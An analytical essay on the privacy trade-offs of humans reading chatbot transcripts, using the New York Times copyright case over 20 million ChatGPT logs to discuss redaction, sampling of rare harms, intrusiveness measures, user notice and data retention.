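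The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. The Times also denied that any user's privacy was at risk (Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). Only its outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access, and they could not make the chats public.

Magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, citing a music copyright case in which Anthropic had produced five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had produced them voluntarily. District judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

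Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the court's limits on how the parties could use the evidence. According to Mondaq, unrelated chats could also matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, since they might show whether ChatGPT competes with news sites. Only the full sample can show what share of ChatGPT's use involves copying, just as safety reviewers need a full sample to measure how common harm is.

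### What the redactions removed and left behind

OpenAI ran the conversations through software meant to remove names, passwords and other private information. Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called the result "frankly mindboggling" and ordered OpenAI to redo the redactions and remove less, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that about 19 billion automatic redactions had made the sample almost unusable (Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). That would average 950 per conversation. The redactions allegedly hid the names of news outlets and reporters, which someone looking for copied articles would search for (Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*).

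Even removing too much doesn't guarantee that users are anonymous. OpenAI reminded the court that in 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. Chats can reveal even more. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* describes a ChatGPT user who asked for help with a police complaint and included their children's names. Washington Post reporters found the chat in a collection from which they read a random sample of only 500. Deleting the account details would have left the children's names in the chat, and the events would have remained even if the names were deleted too.

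### What a sample of 20 million can measure

OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the sample was random and the search complete, the rate is 1.2 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. At that rate, a random sample of one million chats would contain no such case about 30% of the time, so even a sample far larger than people could read may reveal little about harm this rare.

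At the same rate, ten billion chats would include about 12,000 cases, so a tiny percentage can still mean a lot of copying. OpenAI argues that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates.

A large sample can't make up for bad selection or damaged text. In their motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions of those they had requested. If users were more likely to delete chats in which they had got around a paywall, the replacements would make copying look rarer. And if the redactions had hidden half of the cases, the true count would be 48, well outside the confidence interval of roughly 15 to 36 based on the 24 found.

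The publishers also allege that OpenAI already had searchable samples of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and concealed them for nearly two years. OpenAI says the accusations are false and the publishers' demands are an attempt to get users' unrelated chats. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, but OpenAI still relied on them in its brief of 23 October 2026. In early November, both sides were awaiting a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright questions without a trial (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

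### Counting harmless chats read

A simple way to measure the intrusion of a safety review is to count how many harmless chats people read for each harmful one they find. With a precision of *p*, the number is (1 − *p*) / *p*. Here are the results for the million-conversation example:

| What reviewers read | Harmless chats read per harmful one found |
|---|---|
| The 2,000 highest-scoring chats | 3 |
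| Flagged chats | 25 |
| Half flagged, half unflagged | 51 |
| Flagged chats after lowering the threshold | 105 |
| Neyman allocation over two strata | 114 |
| A random sample of all chats | 999 |

By this measure, a random sample is 40 times as intrusive as reading flagged chats. The court sample looks far worse, with about 833,000 other chats handed over for each verbatim copy. OpenAI's proposed search would have reduced that number to between 7 and 49 if it had caught all 24 copies. But software searched the court sample, and a lawyer doesn't necessarily read every chat that is handed over.

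The measure's biggest weakness is that it treats every harmless chat as equally private. A random sample is mostly homework, recipes and code, while a self-harm classifier's false alarms may come from people describing grief, abuse or recovery from an illness. If reading one of those chats is 40 times as intrusive as reading an average chat, the advantage of reviewing flagged chats disappears. That ratio is probably too high for most classifiers, but may be realistic for one that looks for suicidal thoughts.

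The measure doesn't count reading a harmful chat as an intrusion, although a suicidal user may badly want nobody to read theirs. It also ignores how long a chat is and what the reader can do with it. A Microsoft employee who sees one request without the user's name intrudes less than someone who reads a year of chats and can call the police.

Dividing by the number of harmful chats found is also an unfair way to judge random samples, because their purpose is to measure harm. It makes more sense to compare their intrusiveness by how many chats people must read to reach the same precision. Neyman allocation requires people to read only about a third as many chats as a simple random sample does.

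### Telling users

People can't make an informed choice about what to write if they don't know that a stranger may read it. This is also true when the reading isn't for safety review. The contractors Cox described see sensitive personal details while rating ChatGPT's answers. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects people's data is responsible for informing them (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

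A general notice is easy to give but not very informative. OpenAI's post on the court sample listed the two years the sample covered, but users could not tell from it whether their own chats were included. Notifying each user after a review would let people complain if they thought the reading was unjustified. It would also warn someone planning an attack, and it might frighten a person who had confided in ChatGPT about suicide.

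A company could notify people only after dismissing the flag on their chat, perhaps a month later. In the million-conversation example, it would send about 960 notices for every 1,000 flagged chats it reviewed. One advantage of this policy is that the number would embarrass the company.

The main argument against prominent notices is that people will hold back. OpenAI's court brief cites an opinion piece predicting that disclosure "will destroy the candid relationship that makes A.I. useful for mental health". This is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a measurement. The behaviour of businesses is better evidence, since some want zero retention or a review exemption before they will entrust sensitive data to a model. But businesses also have legal and contractual obligations, so their behaviour doesn't show how a lonely teenager would react.

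OpenAI could test this by showing a clear notice to randomly chosen users and comparing their chats with those of other users. If the notice stopped 10% of harmful conversations, the million-conversation classifier would raise only about 80 fewer flags per million chats, out of 20,780. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 50 million chats in each group, even if every chat were independent. The company would also need to ask users about their well-being, since fewer alarming chats could mean that users are less distressed or that they are disclosing less.

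### Redacting and showing excerpts first

A safety reviewer rarely needs a user's name to decide whether a chat is dangerous, so hiding it by default has little effect on the review. Other details matter more, because a school's name or a date can help distinguish a credible plan from a vague fantasy. The court dispute shows how easily automatic redaction can remove the details a reader is looking for. Consistent labels such as "school A" would preserve more meaning than blanks. Staff could reveal the real details after a reviewer confirmed a serious risk, since the police would need them to act.

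Reviewers could also read a short excerpt first and open the whole chat only if the excerpt looked worrying. Microsoft's system works a little like this, since its staff retrieve individual requests. Suppose reviewers read excerpts from 1,000 flagged chats and dismiss 70% of the harmless ones and 10% of the harmful ones. They would then open about 288 harmless chats and 35 harmful ones in full, or roughly eight harmless chats per harmful one, instead of 25 if they opened every chat. They would miss about four harmful chats and would still have seen part of every harmless one.

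Those error rates are invented, and they would probably be worse for long chats, where excerpts are more likely to mislead.

### How long to keep transcripts

University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger disputed OpenAI's privacy arguments in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* on the grounds that nobody can steal or demand a transcript that no longer exists. He argued that a company that cared about privacy would not collect all this data to begin with.

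A court order can also override a promise to delete chats. In 2025, the court in the Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve logs, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts but, according to OpenAI, exempted business customers with zero-retention contracts. Ordinary users had to wait for OpenAI to win back their ability to delete chats.

Companies may need to keep transcripts because some dangers emerge slowly. Adam Raine's alleged flags rose over more than four months, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days could not have compared April with December. It could keep weekly flag counts without the text, but a list of who has been flagged for self-harm is very sensitive. Staff also need the text to judge an appeal or recheck an old ban.

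Random sampling doesn't require a large archive. A company can select chats at random as they come in, keep those transcripts until someone has read them, and delete the rest on schedule. If it reviewed 1,000 of every million chats, it would set aside only 0.1% of them.

OpenAI's long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages so that it can't read them itself, and having software detect safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers. If OpenAI applies this strictly, chats that the software misses will have no chance of being selected for human review.
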